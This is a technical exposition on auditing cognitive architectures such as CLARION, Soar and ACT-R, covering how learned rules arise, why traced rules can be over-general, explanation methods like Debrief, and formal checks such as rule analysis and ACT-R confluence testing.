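The bottom level is a neural network with three layers. Its inputs describe what the agent currently perceives, its goal and its working memory as pairs of a dimension and a value, such as (colour, red) or (distance, near), with one input unit for each pair. Each output unit stands for an action, and its activation is the network's estimate of how good that action would be. The units in the middle layer have no such labels.

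The network learns these estimates, called Q-values, from reward. If the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, receives reward $r$ and finds itself in situation $y$, the error in the estimate is

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b) - Q(x,a)$$

where $\max_b Q(y,b)$ is the value of the best action available next. For example, the network might value rolling forward at 0.5. The robot rolls forward and gets no reward yet, but is now in a position where the best action has a value of 0.9. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. Training then adjusts weights throughout the network to reduce this error. Because the network uses many of the same weights in other situations, what it learned about this block can also change how it treats a different one.

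The top level consists of rules that connect a condition to an action. Conditions and actions are concepts. (CLARION's literature calls them chunks, a term Soar uses for learned rules and ACT-R uses for records of facts.) Each concept has a node at the top level, linked to nodes at the bottom level for its dimension–value pairs. The slides give the example of "table-1", which is large and white and has four legs. When the top level activates "table-1", the links activate "large", "white" and "four legs" at the bottom level. The links also work in the other direction, so a pattern at the bottom level can activate the concept.

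Rules enter the top level in several ways. A programmer or instructor can supply them, the agent can generate candidates and test them, or it can extract them from what the network does successfully. They too have numbers attached. When several rules match, CLARION picks one at random, with better odds for rules of higher utility, which it calculates as benefit minus cost. The benefit of a rule with $p$ successful and $m$ unsuccessful uses is, with the default settings,

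$$\frac{1 + p}{2 + p + m}$$

so a new rule starts at 0.5, and one with eight successes and two failures has 0.75. The cost depends on how long the rule takes to run compared with the average. A printout of the rules' text would leave out these numbers, just as it would in ACT-R.

### How CLARION combines the levels

On each step, the network assigns a value to every possible action, and CLARION draws one at random, favouring those with higher values. The matching rules at the top level separately select an action. CLARION can turn the two results into a single action in several ways.

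The simplest is to pick one level at random and follow it. The probabilities can be fixed, or they can depend on how well each source has done so far. In that case the probability of following the network is

$$P_{\text{net}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{net}}\,c_{\text{net}}}{\sum_g \beta_g\,c_g}$$

where $c$ is a success rate, $\beta$ is a weighting that the designer sets, and the sum covers the network and each group of rules. If the network has succeeded 80% of the time, and a group of extracted rules and a group supplied by a programmer have each succeeded 60% of the time, equal weightings give the network a probability of 0.8/2.0 = 0.4.

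Suppose the robot is 7 inches from the block, and every matching rule in both groups tells it to roll closer. The network gives closing the gripper a value of 0.8 and rolling closer a value of 0.6. CLARION converts the values into probabilities with

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/\theta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)/\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ controls how random the choice is. With $\theta$ = 0.1, the network's choice is to close the gripper 88% of the time. Since CLARION follows the network in 40% of cases, the robot closes its gripper in about 35% of them, although an engineer with a full printout of the rules would expect it never to do so.

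CLARION can instead merge the two sets of values before it draws an action. If the rules give rolling closer a value of 1 and closing the gripper a value of 0, a plain average with the network's values gives 0.8 for rolling and 0.4 for gripping. The robot now closes its gripper only about 2% of the time. A rule with a negative conclusion can veto an action that the network favours. In two other methods, one level sends its result to the other, which uses both that result and its own knowledge to make the decision. Wilson and colleagues expect the top level to correct the bottom one mostly in reasoning, and the bottom level to use guidance from the top mostly in skilled performance.

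An auditor therefore has to know which method the agent used and with what probabilities. The regulating subsystem may change these probabilities during a run. If CLARION picked one level at random, a log can record which level produced the action. If it merged the values, the action may have depended on both levels, so a useful log records both sets of values from before the merger.

### Knowledge in both levels or only one

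The two levels of CLARION can contain the same knowledge because each can learn from the other. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) contrasts this with ACT-R, whose models usually start from facts and turn them into skills through practice. In CLARION a skill can develop first in the network. If an action succeeds, the agent can then write a rule whose condition is the current situation and whose conclusion is that action. The network keeps what it learned, so the agent now has the knowledge in both levels. The network can also learn from a rule. If an instructor supplies one, the agent follows it and the network gradually learns to favour the same action.

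Either process can be incomplete. A rule an instructor has just supplied exists only at the top level. A skill stays only in the network if its successes never meet the criterion for writing a rule.

Wilson and colleagues used this difference to simulate a 1993 experiment by Curran and Keele. Volunteers responded to an X that appeared in one of four positions in a repeating sequence, and they got faster as they learned it. One group was less aware of the sequence, one was more aware of it, and one learned it intentionally. The groups performed differently when this was their only task, but not when they had to do a second task at the same time. The simulation reproduced this pattern. Its network learned the sequence in every case, but the modellers made it harder for the agent to write rules when simulating the less aware group, made it easier for the more aware group, and put the sequence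 into the top level themselves for the intentional group.

The simulation is modest evidence about people, because the modellers chose the settings for each group and converted the model's errors into response times with a formula they could adjust. It matters to an auditor because it contains agents that have learned the same sequence, some with rules that describe it and some with few or none. An agent can therefore know a great deal even if a printout of its rules is short.

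Editing the printout also has limited effect. If an engineer deletes the rule "if the block is within 8 inches, close the gripper" after the arm has changed, the network may still favour that action at that distance. The action could even meet the criterion again, which would recreate the rule. Retraining only the network leaves the old rule in place. The two copies also aren't identical, because a rule either applies or doesn't, while the network assigns a value to every action in every situation, including situations that no rule mentions. To remove a piece of knowledge from CLARION, an engineer has to change both levels and then test the agent's behaviour.

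### A language model as the implicit level

CLARION's original networks are small. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Ron Sun (2024) proposes replacing them with language models, which hold far more implicit knowledge and can communicate in ordinary language. He lists five possible roles for a model in CLARION. It could handle perception, conversation or movement, serve as a memory, or take over every implicit process. He prefers the last because it is the most general.

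Sun argues that language models resemble human intuition and instinct. People acquire intuition through much repeated experience, often by picking up statistical patterns they can't put into words. Training on text also involves much repetition and extracts statistical patterns. One objection is that language models can reason step by step, which people usually do explicitly. In 2024 Sun answered that the models had only a limited ability to do this, as do implicit processes in people. By 2025 developers had trained models that did very well at mathematical reasoning, and Sun answered that intuition can be trained too. For example, an experienced mathematician may see what a hypothesis implies before doing any analysis.

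That reply protects the theory, but if both weak and strong reasoning are compatible with intuition, a model's performance can't show whether Sun has classified the model correctly. The audit doesn't depend on that classification, because the weights have no separate entries that an engineer can read, whether they contain intuition or something closer to deliberate reasoning.

In Sun's design, the two levels communicate in words, which he compares to an inner dialogue. The top level prompts the language model and can use explicit knowledge to check, refine, or replace its answer. His 2024 paper gives a small demonstration with a puzzle about planting four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. A language model failed when prompted to assume three-dimensional space. It correctly placed the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron when the prompt also said that the problem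 had a simple solution and asked for fewer than 30 words. Sun takes this as support for guidance by symbolic processes, but the support is weak because a person wrote the extra sentences and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The demonstration does show that failing to get a correct answer from a model is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

The 2025 paper specifies the design in more detail. In its main example, someone asks an agent in an unfamiliar house to bring a knife. The action subsystem has no relevant rules, so it prompts its language model, which suggests thinking the problem over. The action subsystem then passes the goal and the situation to the reasoning subsystem through working memory. The reasoning subsystem's explicit facts don't help either, but another language model suggests trying the kitchen. This suggestion returns through working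 memory, and the agent goes to the kitchen, where it repeats the process to work out where the knife might be.

A complete printout of the symbols would include the request, the prompts and the sentence about trying the kitchen, so the exchange between the levels is easier to read than in the original CLARION, where links activated nodes. But the printout would not include the fact that people usually keep knives in kitchens, which the suggestion depends on. The engineer could ask the model for its reason, but the answer would be another output from the same weights.

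Some of the readable entries would also come from language models. In Sun's specification, a model can summarise past episodes, identify important memories, and generate rules for the top level when prompted. Such a rule is readable but may not describe what the model does. Another model may estimate how far the agent has satisfied its motives, and that estimate determines the reward. An engineer could then see that an action earned a high reward but not why.

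This design can still store the same knowledge twice. The specification allows the top level to pass knowledge to the model by fine-tuning, which changes the weights, or by putting it in the prompt, which doesn't. After fine-tuning, deleting a rule from the top level leaves a copy in the weights. If the agent used only prompts, deleting the rule keeps it out of later prompts, though the model may have learned something similar in its original training.

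Most language-model agents outside CLARION lack this two-way arrangement. Many store successful procedures as text, often called workflows. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that a stored workflow resembles only CLARION's explicit side until the agent can run it with little computation, estimate when it applies, and switch to another method when the workflow is unsafe or the situation is too unfamiliar.

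Sun's 2025 paper uses imagined examples and reports no tests of the full design. But it builds on parts that other researchers had already tried, such as Park and colleagues' 2023 generative agents, which store experiences as text, draw general conclusions from them, and retrieve them to plan what to do.

Experiments have begun on one part of the new CLARION. In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, Killian and Sun (2025) use SBERT as the bottom level. This language model converts a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and it doesn't write text. Their program moves a window along the text and extracts rules about short sequences of words for the top level. They are testing whether it can predict writers' personalities from a collection of essays. In June 2025 they said the experiments were ongoing and the results showed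 potential for better performance and explanations, but they gave no scores.

This system tests whether CLARION can learn rules from a language model, but it doesn't test the inner dialogue, because SBERT can't answer a prompt. Its printout would list rules that link particular phrases to personality traits, but would omit what SBERT has learned about the meaning of whole sentences. If the system correctly classified an essay that contained none of the listed phrases, the rules would not explain how.

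## Tracing where a learned rule came from and why the agent acted

The rules that CLARION extracts from a network have no derivation, because the network has no separate reasoning steps for the program to record. Soar builds new rules from the firings of older ones, so an engineer can trace a learned rule back to the reasoning behind it. But even a complete trace doesn't guarantee that the rule is right, and it is rarely the explanation people want when they ask why a robot did something.

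### How Soar writes a rule

Soar learns when the agent's existing rules don't settle what to do next. According to Laird, such an impasse occurs when no rule proposes an operator, when preferences don't decide between competing operators, or when no rule carries out the selected operator. Soar then creates a substate, a separate part of working memory where the agent works on the problem with its ordinary rules. The state above the substate is called the superstate.

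When the gripper robot has no rule to carry out "pick-up", it selects a smaller operator in the substate, such as moving the gripper over the block, and a rule sends the command to the motors. The command is linked to the superstate, so it is a result in Soar's sense.

*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of Soar's online manual, describes how Soar starts to build a new rule as soon as an existing rule creates a result. The new rule will produce the same result in one step. Soar begins with the firing that created the result and traces the origin of each element that firing tested. If an element was already in the superstate, the test becomes a condition of the new rule. If another rule created the element within the substate, Soar examines the conditions of that rule's firing in the same way. At the end, all the conditions refer to the superstate, so the new rule can fire before an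 impasse arises.

If the learned rule named the exact objects involved, it would work only for that one block. Soar therefore has to determine which elements can vary and which variables refer to the same object. Two variables share an identity if they are the same variable within one rule, or if one rule's action created the element that another rule's condition tested. Variables don't share an identity just because their values are equal. If the gripper is 3 inches above the table and there are 3 blocks on the table, Soar uses different variables for the two numbers unless the rules connected them. Soar keeps any specific value a rule required, such as "red", and any limit, such as "less than 7".

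Earlier versions recorded which elements the rules had tested, but not the variables and limits in the rules. An agent that does arithmetic learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 but learns only 8 in version 9.6. The manual shows one rule from each version for a subtraction such as 500 − 7. The older rule applies only if the current column is 0 minus 7 and the next two top digits are 0 and then 5, and it always writes 3. The newer rule applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, the next top digit is less than 1 and the one after that is at least 1. It takes the answer from the agent's subtraction facts.

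Eight rules are much easier to read than 1,263, but each covers more situations, so a mistake in one can do more damage. According to Laird, ACT-R combines pairs of rules that fire in succession, and must learn the same combination several times before using it. Soar instead summarises a whole substate, however many rules fired there, and can use the new rule after learning it once. A single unusual episode can therefore permanently change a Soar agent's behaviour. Learning is off by default in Soar, so an auditor should first check whether anyone turned it on.

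### Tracing a rule to five firings

Soar's *explain* page documents the command for examining a learned rule. Its example is a rule for a gripper that moves blocks, with this name:

`chunk*apply*move-gripper-above*pass*top-state*OpNoChange*t6-1`

The learned rule's name records where the rule came from. According to the naming scheme on Soar's *chunk* page, it contains the name of the rule that produced the result, the type of impasse (here, an operator that no rule carried out), the decision cycle, and the learned rule's number within that cycle.

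The rule has 14 conditions and 2 actions. It applies if the agent has selected "pick-up" for a block, nothing is on top of the block, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else. The agent must also not be evaluating operators. Several conditions only locate the part of working memory that connects to the gripper. The actions send the command "move-gripper-above" and name the block as the destination.

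The command traces the rule to five firings, which Soar numbers 27 to 31.

| Firing | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| 27 | Linked the substate to the top state, which describes the world |
| 28 | Labelled the substate with the name of the operator, "pick-up" |
| 29 | Recorded which block the agent wanted to move |
| 30 | Proposed moving the gripper above that block |
| 31 | Sent the command to the gripper |

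An engineer would start with firing 31, which created the result. Four of its seven conditions matched elements that firings 27 and 30 had created in the substate, and the other three matched the superstate. Five of firing 30's nine conditions also matched the superstate: the block was clear, and there was a gripper that was raised, empty and above something else. These two firings therefore account for eight of the learned rule's conditions, and the remaining six must come from the other three firings.

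The engineer can view each firing with its variables or with the values it matched. The values show that the block was B3 and that the gripper was above T1. The view with variables also gives identity numbers, which can prevent misreadings. In the manual's printout, the block is `<b1>` in the conditions but `<c1>` in the action, so a reader might think the gripper was going somewhere else. Both variables have identity number 161, so they refer to the same block.

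Soar keeps these detailed records only if someone has switched on recording, which is off by default. The developers often leave it on when debugging because it adds little overhead. After a run with default settings, an auditor will find the learned rule but may not be able to see how Soar derived it.

The trace also ends at the superstate. It shows that the rule relied on the block being clear, but not how the agent established that. If one of the firings came from a rule the agent had learned earlier, the engineer has to open that rule's record too. Soar often builds rules from other learned rules when there are several levels of substates, and an error in the lower rule can carry over to the higher one. With the default naming scheme, the names of rules built this way start with a marker such as `chunk-x2`.

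### Why a fully traced rule can be wrong

As mentioned earlier, Laird describes Soar's current method as ensuring that a learned rule is correct relative to the reasoning it summarises. The manual lists exceptions. Its standard is that if Soar held the rule back, the agent should go through the original reasoning again and reach the same results. In symbols,

$$C(s) = R(s) \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ in which the rule matches}$$

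where $C(s)$ is what the learned rule produces and $R(s)$ is what reasoning in the substate would produce. A rule is over-general if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have happened. The derivation covers only the situation in which the agent learned the rule, so the rule can agree with the reasoning there and disagree elsewhere.

One cause of overly general rules is that the result depended partly on the agent's preferences. A robot might be able to grip a block from above or from the side. If a shelf hangs over the block, an evaluation rule rejects the grip from above, so the robot grips from the side. By default, Soar doesn't trace this kind of rejection. The learned rule may therefore leave out the shelf, and the robot will grip any block within reach from the side, even when there is no shelf.

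The omission was deliberate, because Soar's designers assumed that preferences help an agent find an answer faster but do not determine whether the answer is right. Some programmers, however, rely on preferences for correctness. Soar always traces two types, "require" and "prohibit", because these express what is allowed. If the programmer had prohibited the grip from above instead of rejecting it, the learned rule would include the shelf. A setting called `add-osk` makes Soar trace the other relevant preferences as well.

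A rule can also depend on the absence of something. In a substate, the robot might note every obstacle it finds and move forward if it has noted none. Soar has no general way to work out which conditions in the superstate would result in there being no note, so it leaves the test out of the learned rule. The rule may then send the robot forward when there is an obstacle. The programmer can avoid this by storing the notes in the superstate, because Soar can include a test for the absence of something there.

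Random choices cause a different problem. If the robot chooses at random whether to go left or right around a table and happens to go left, a rule learned from that choice would make it go left every time. Such a rule can't be correct by the manual's standard, because the original reasoning could have produced either result.

Several matches can also produce a single result. If three cups are on a table, a rule might fire once for each cup and add the mark "cups present" to the substate each time. Working memory stores this mark only once, and a second rule uses it to request one tray. The learned rule goes directly from a cup to a request, so it fires once for each cup and requests three trays.

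Some results depend on the agent having run out of options. For example, a robot may try every operator it has and conclude from the next impasse that it has finished. If this reasoning tested nothing in the superstate, the new rule would have no conditions, so Soar rejects it. But the result remains, and a later rule that uses it can be over-general.

Wray, Laird and Jones (1996), in *Compilation of Non-Contemporaneous Constraints*, studied another problem, which arises when the situation changes while the agent is still reasoning. If a robot found that a block was far away and later that it was near, a rule built from both findings could require the block to be far and near at once, so it would never fire. They implemented a solution in Soar that removed the problem in some situations.

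Soar can also learn rules that are too narrow. A rule's conditions can't contain a calculation, so Soar can't write a rule that applies if two numbers add up to less than 5. If the agent's reasoning included such a test, the rule it learns applies only to the particular numbers from that episode. This is usually less harmful than an over-general rule, because the agent can still reason through other cases in a substate.

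### Rules based on recalled facts

Recall from semantic or episodic memory is harder to audit because the derivation can look complete. For example, the robot may query semantic memory for the reach of its arm while in a substate. Memory returns 8 inches, the block is 7 inches away, and the robot adds the mark "close-enough-for-pickup" to the superstate. The engineer can find the recalled fact in the derivation. But Soar puts this fact in the substate, and only tests of the superstate become conditions of the learned rule. The rule therefore doesn't require the fact to still be in memory.

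The rule may contain the 8 as a fixed number, or it may have no limit, since according to the manual, constraints involving recalled knowledge can be lost. If the 8 is fixed and a technician fits a 6-inch arm, correcting the fact in semantic memory won't correct the robot's behaviour. The learned rule fires before an impasse arises, so the robot no longer looks up its reach.

Soar's learning mechanism also has no access to why memory returned one record rather than another. Semantic memory might hold both an 8-inch and a 6-inch record, and return the 8-inch one because the agent's recent use of it had raised its activation. The derivation would show that memory returned 8 inches, but not why. An hour later the same request might return 6 inches, while the learned rule would still use 8. Queries to episodic memory have the same problem.

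One solution is for the robot to retrieve the fact about its reach in the superstate. The learned rule can then compare the block's distance with the retrieved value, so correcting the fact also corrects the decision. But the robot has to retrieve the fact before the rule can fire, which gives up some of the speed that learning was meant to provide.

Some programmers leave this condition out on purpose. If a robot learns a task from spoken instructions, a rule that requires the instructions to be in working memory is of little use, because somebody would have to repeat them each time. The programmer can instead store the instructions in semantic memory and have the robot recall them in the substate, so that the learned rule works without them. The manual advises that the rules used in the substate also test the corresponding parts of the superstate, so that the new rule doesn't become too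 general. An auditor therefore can't treat every rule based on recall as a fault.

### What Soar detects and blocks

Soar collects statistics on learning for the whole run and, if the explainer was recording, for individual rules. It can detect more problems than it can block, and its documentation is inconsistent about some of them.

| Problem | Shown in the statistics | Protection |
|---|---|---|
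| Preferences influenced the result | No separate count | `add-osk` adds the missing conditions |
| Something was absent from the substate | Yes, for the run and for each recorded rule | Soar rejects the rule if `allow-local-negations` is off, but it is on by default |
| Soar chose an operator by chance | No separate count | The manual chapter describes automatic rejection, but the command page describes the filter as not yet enabled |
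| Several matches became one element | No separate count | None yet |
| The agent recalled a fact or an episode | Yes, for the run | The command page lists a filter, `allow-opaque`, but describes it as not yet enabled |
| The agent ran out of options | Yes, if Soar skipped the rule for this reason | Soar learns no rule if the reasoning tested a special mark, `^quiescence t` |

The documentation also contradicts itself on `add-osk`. The list of settings on the command page shows it as on, but the text below the list and the manual chapter both describe it as off by default. An engineer should print the settings of the installed version and try the doubtful cases on a small test agent. If the test agent chooses at random between left and right and then learns to go left every time, the filter for chance isn't working.

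Turning on all the protection has drawbacks. With `allow-local-negations` off, some agents learn no rules at all because so much of their reasoning tests for the absence of something. According to the manual, ignoring such tests is safe in some designs. Tracing more preferences slows Soar down and makes the learned rules more specific.

Defaults also change between versions. Soar 9.6.3 introduced a setting that, by default, treats each named attribute as having only one value at a time (Soar, 2024). This allows Soar to merge conditions it would otherwise keep separate. The developers considered the change unlikely to harm existing projects, but an agent could learn different rules from the same experience before and after the update. A record of where a rule came from should therefore include Soar's version and settings. Engineers need other methods, such as model checking, to establish that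 no rule, learned or written by hand, can break a safety requirement.

### Three kinds of explanation

Most people who ask why the robot closed its gripper don't want a list of rule firings. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) distinguishes three kinds of explanation, using the example of a program that has concluded that a clogged fuel filter stopped a car's engine. A reasoning trace gives the steps. The user reported that the engine spluttered, and the program has a rule that links spluttering to the filter. A strategic explanation gives the plan, which was to check three subsystems, starting with the fuel system because the symptoms suggested a fault there. A deep explanation gives the cause, which is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

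Reasoning traces go back to MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. When MYCIN asked for information, the user could ask why and see the rules that had led to the question. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the user could ask how. These traces were useful for finding errors, but they could not justify the rules. For example, MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven because the drug discolours young children's teeth, but that reason was not in the program, so no trace could include it.

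When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students, he found that the rules left out much of the knowledge needed to explain them. In a later program, NEOMYCIN, he stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical rules. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN could answer that it was looking into the patient's medical history to complete its information about the case. William Swartout's XPLAIN generated its own rules from a model of the subject and recorded which principles each part came from, so that it could justify them.

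Southwick also faults traces because they include rules that only do bookkeeping, depend on how well the programmer chose names, and give a beginner the same answer they give the designer. He warns that an explanation can make users comfortable with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

Soar's explain command gives reasoning traces. A strategic explanation of the side grip would need to include the rule that rejected the grip from above. With `add-osk` off, the derivation omits this rule, so an engineer who starts from the derivation may explain the choice poorly as well as miss an error. A deep explanation would need facts about arms and shelves that the agent may not contain.

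### Replaying a decision without some of its causes

In 1994, Johnson, in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, described a program that explains decisions without listing rules. Debrief was part of TacAir-Soar, the Soar agent that flew simulated fighter aircraft. After a mission, a user could select an event and ask the simulated pilot to explain it. Debrief then looked for the factors whose absence would have changed the decision. In symbols, a factor $f$ of situation $S$ counts if

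$$D(S \setminus \{f\}) \neq D(S)$$

where $D$ is the decision the agent makes and $S \setminus \{f\}$ is the same situation without $f$.

Debrief first needs to recover the situation in which the agent made a decision. During the mission, it records the decisions the programmer has marked as explainable and any changes in the relevant parts of working memory. It stores these records as learned rules. A typical run produces several hundred of them, whereas a full log would contain more than 6,000 rule firings. Later it reconstructs the agent's state from these records, disconnects the copy from the flight simulator, and has the agent make the decision again.

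Johnson's example is the decision to start using weapons against an aircraft that the agent had already identified as hostile. Debrief first checks that the agent makes the same decision in the reconstructed situation. This check is necessary because Debrief records the state only after Soar has selected the operator, by which time the state may already have changed. Debrief then removes one factor at a time and reruns the decision. If a factor is a complex object, such as the other aircraft, Debrief then removes its properties one by one.

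The analysis took seven reruns, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to identify which of its properties did. The relevant properties included that the agent knew the aircraft was hostile, had radar contact with it, had chosen a path to intercept it, and had permission to attack under the rules of engagement. According to the explanation, the agent might have flown closer in slightly different circumstances.

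Soar's learning keeps the number of reruns low. The first rerun produces a learned rule that lists the conditions under which the agent would use its weapons. If a changed situation still meets these conditions, the rule gives the result immediately, so Debrief doesn't need to rerun the decision. The same rules can help explain similar decisions on other missions.

Users could also ask why the agent held a belief. If they asked why it believed it had permission to attack, Debrief answered that the other aircraft was hostile, that the agent had identified it electronically, and that a radar plane had confirmed the identification. Johnson put more work into this type of question after trials with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who often wanted to challenge statements in the explanations. The pilots found the explanations very helpful for judging whether the agent behaved properly. Johnson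 gives no figures for this and doesn't compare Debrief with another form of explanation, so the trials don't show whether the explanations helped pilots catch more errors.

Debrief deliberately leaves out which rules fired. This suits a pilot, but it doesn't tell an engineer which rule to repair. Debrief can also miss decisions that the agent made because something was absent, as Soar's learning can, for the same reason. Johnson recommends storing an explicit value such as "unknown", which Debrief can remove like any other factor.

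Removing one factor at a time also misses factors that are each sufficient on their own. The gripper robot might have one rule that proposes a grip if the block is close enough, and another that proposes it if the instructor repeats the command. If both conditions hold, the robot still grips when either is removed, so an auditor would conclude that neither mattered. The auditor would have to remove both together to find them, and the number of combinations grows quickly, with 190 pairs for just 20 factors.

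A rerun also uses the rules the agent has when someone asks the question. If the agent has learned new rules since the mission, it may make the same decision for a different reason, and the initial check won't reveal this. An auditor who wants to explain the original decision should save a copy of the rules, the settings and any learned numbers from that time. If Soar chose the operator at random, even an exact copy may decide differently.

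### An agent that reasons about its own processes

In Debrief, a special set of rules examines the agent's decisions. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) propose that agents do this reasoning with the memories and decision cycle they already use for everything else. The Common Model describes abstractly what ACT-R, Soar and a related architecture, Sigma, share. Metacognition is reasoning about cognition, such as noticing that one has forgotten a word. In their proposal, the agent does it by applying its ordinary reasoning to explicit representations of its own abilities and processes in working memory.

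The proposal adds three sources of information to working memory. Each module reports its current state, such as a failed retrieval, an uncertain result, or an answer that seems to be in memory but hasn't been retrieved. Episodic memory lets the agent recall earlier steps of its reasoning. Working memory can also represent imagined situations, marked in some way so that the agent doesn't confuse them with the present. Soar already has much of this, since an impasse creates a substate that describes what went wrong and where the agent can try out actions. ACT-R has neither this mechanism nor a separate episodic memory.

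Laird and colleagues give the example of a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator. For each item, it opens the door, fetches the item, puts it in and closes the door. When the instructor tells it to improve, the robot recalls its actions from episodic memory and finds that it keeps closing the door only to open it again. It imagines having just stored an item with others still to store, and suppresses closing the door. Soar's learning, or its equivalent in another architecture, turns this into a rule for the future.

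A robot like this could explain why it now leaves the door open, since it reasoned in working memory and episodic memory may have kept that reasoning. But its new rule would depend on recalled episodes, which the manual lists among the sources of incorrect rules. If the rule lacked the condition about waiting items, the robot would leave the refrigerator open after the last item. Its explanation might still sound sensible, because the recalled reasoning would include the missing condition.

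Under the proposal, an agent still couldn't directly inspect its long-term memories, including its own production rules. It could reason only about what reaches working memory. Laird and colleagues accept this limit because it allows efficient processing and fits what scientists know about memory in the brain.

MIDCA and CLARION instead have separate modules that monitor the rest of the system. In this type of design, the monitor can have access to the agent's procedural knowledge. This could make explanations fuller, but an auditor would also have to check the monitor. The 2025 paper presents a framework with worked examples but no experiments, so it doesn't show which design explains behaviour more accurately.

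Even with more information in working memory, an agent may also explain its actions wrongly because its theory of its own mind is wrong. Laird and colleagues count partial and even incorrect theories of one's own mind as part of metacognition, and an agent may form its theory from books or from what other agents tell it. A robot that has read about human forgetting might blame a missed object on poor memory when the real cause was a rule that never requested the retrieval. As with language models' accounts of their own reasoning, an auditor has to check the explanation against the system's records, or change the supposed cause and rerun the decision.

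## Proving that a rule-based agent meets its requirements

A trace or a replay explains a decision the agent has already made. A requirement such as "the gripper never closes while someone's hand is in the way" applies to every situation the agent could meet, including those that appear in no log. An engineer has to reason about the rules themselves to prove that the agent meets it. The methods range from comparing rules in pairs to searching every state the agent can reach.

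### Checking the rules on their own

An engineer can find some faults without running the agent. Suppose the gripper robot has these three rules:

1. If a block is less than 8 inches away, mark it as reachable.
2. If a block is less than 6 inches away and the gripper is empty, mark it as reachable.
3. If a block is marked as reachable and is hot, mark it as unreachable.

Rule 2 is redundant because rule 1 gives the same result whenever rule 2 applies. The redundancy does no harm until someone edits the rules. If a technician fits a 5-inch arm and an engineer changes the 8 in rule 1 to a 5, rule 2 will still mark a block 5.5 inches away as reachable.

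Rules 1 and 3 contradict each other if a hot block is 4 inches away, because the block gets both marks. Rule 3 is also circular, since it changes the status that it tests. If each new mark replaces the old one, rules 1 and 3 could overwrite each other's marks forever. A case is also missing, because no rule marks a block 8 or more inches away.

A program can check for all four faults. Let $C_i$ be the conditions of rule $i$. Rule 2 is redundant because $C_2$ implies $C_1$ and both rules have the same conclusion. Two rules with incompatible conclusions contradict each other if some situation satisfies the conditions of both. A case is missing if a situation that can arise satisfies no rule's conditions. To find circular rules, the program links each rule to every rule that tests the first rule's conclusion, then looks for loops. An agent with 100,000 rules has about 5 billion pairs to compare,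 which is feasible for a computer. However, comparing pairs misses faults that arise only from three or more rules.

Some results will not be errors. ACT-R modellers often let rules compete on purpose, and a Soar agent can learn from the impasse that a missing case causes. Therefore, someone who knows the design has to review each result.

Hillmer Chona and Frank Ritter built Scaper, a static analyser that checks the code of ACT-R models without running it. They describe it in *Proceedings of ICCM 2025* (eds. Hough and Sibert, 2025). Scaper checks whether a model uses every type of declarative chunk it defines, and whether the slots named in the rules match those definitions. A misspelt slot name, for example, could prevent a rule from ever matching. Scaper doesn't look for contradictions or loops.

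Chona and Ritter tried Scaper on models from the ACT-R publication repository. It could fully analyse only 26 of 155 code files, which took about 5 seconds. The rest had none of the definitions it looks for, some because they used an older version of ACT-R. In the 26 files, 6 of the 152 defined chunk types were unused, and 270 slots in rules, about 4% of those it could compare, did not match their definitions.

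Chona and Ritter don't classify these findings as errors, since the findings may come from unused or debugging code. They also did not test whether any of the findings changed a model's results. Their paper gives two different totals for the number of rules (1,212 and 1,222) and for the number of chunks without a defined type (771 and 581). Scaper is useful for tidying a model, but a model that passes all of Scaper's checks can still do the wrong thing.

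### A formal definition of ACT-R

A proof about an agent's behaviour needs an exact definition of the steps the agent can take. Gall and Frühwirth argued in 2017 that ACT-R had a well-defined psychological theory but no exact definition of its computation. Its several implementations each had technical peculiarities, which made it hard to compare them or to prove anything about a model.

They define a state as all the declarative chunks, the chunk in each buffer, the time until the rules can use that chunk, and some additional information. The system changes state when a rule fires. The version they use for analysis leaves out timing and the method of choosing between matching rules, so any matching rule may fire.

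Gall and Frühwirth also translated ACT-R models into Constraint Handling Rules (CHR), a programming language in which each rule replaces some items in a collection with others. Researchers already had methods for proving properties of CHR programs. One item contains all the chunks, and each buffer has its own item. Each ACT-R rule becomes a CHR rule that removes these items, checks that the buffers contain what the original rule requires, and puts back updated versions. They proved that the translation is sound and complete, which means the CHR program can take exactly the steps their definition allows.

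### Whether the firing order can change the outcome

If several rules match, the result may depend on which one fires. A model is confluent if it doesn't. Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R*, use the CHR translation to test for this. In symbols, a model is confluent if

$$\sigma \to^* \sigma_1 \ \text{ and } \ \sigma \to^* \sigma_2 \quad \text{imply} \quad \sigma_1 \to^* \sigma' \ \text{ and } \ \sigma_2 \to^* \sigma' \ \text{ for some } \sigma'$$

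where each $\sigma$ is a state and $\to^*$ means "can lead to, in any number of steps". Whatever choices the model makes, it can still arrive at a common state.

Because a model can have infinitely many states, the test constructs only the smallest states in which each pair of rules can both apply. From each of these states, it fires the two rules separately and checks whether the results can lead to the same state. These small states are enough because a CHR rule that applies in a state also applies in any larger state that contains it. Some of the constructed states are impossible in ACT-R, for example because they put two chunks in one buffer. Gall and Frühwirth proved that adding more items can never make such a state valid, so the test can ignore these states.

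The example is a model that counts. Its one rule applies when the goal contains a number and the model has recalled the next number. The rule writes that next number into the goal and requests the fact that gives its successor. The model is confluent if every number has only one successor in memory. If the model represents a child who has learned that both 3 and 4 come after 2, the request can return either fact and the model is not confluent. The test then shows the smallest states that cannot lead to a common result, which helps the modeller find the cause.

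The ACT-R robot that stores its arm's reach as both 6 inches and 8 inches has the same problem. If a model is confluent, its final result is the same whichever rule fires, so an auditor can predict that result without knowing the rules' utilities. The auditor would still need the utilities to predict how long the model takes.

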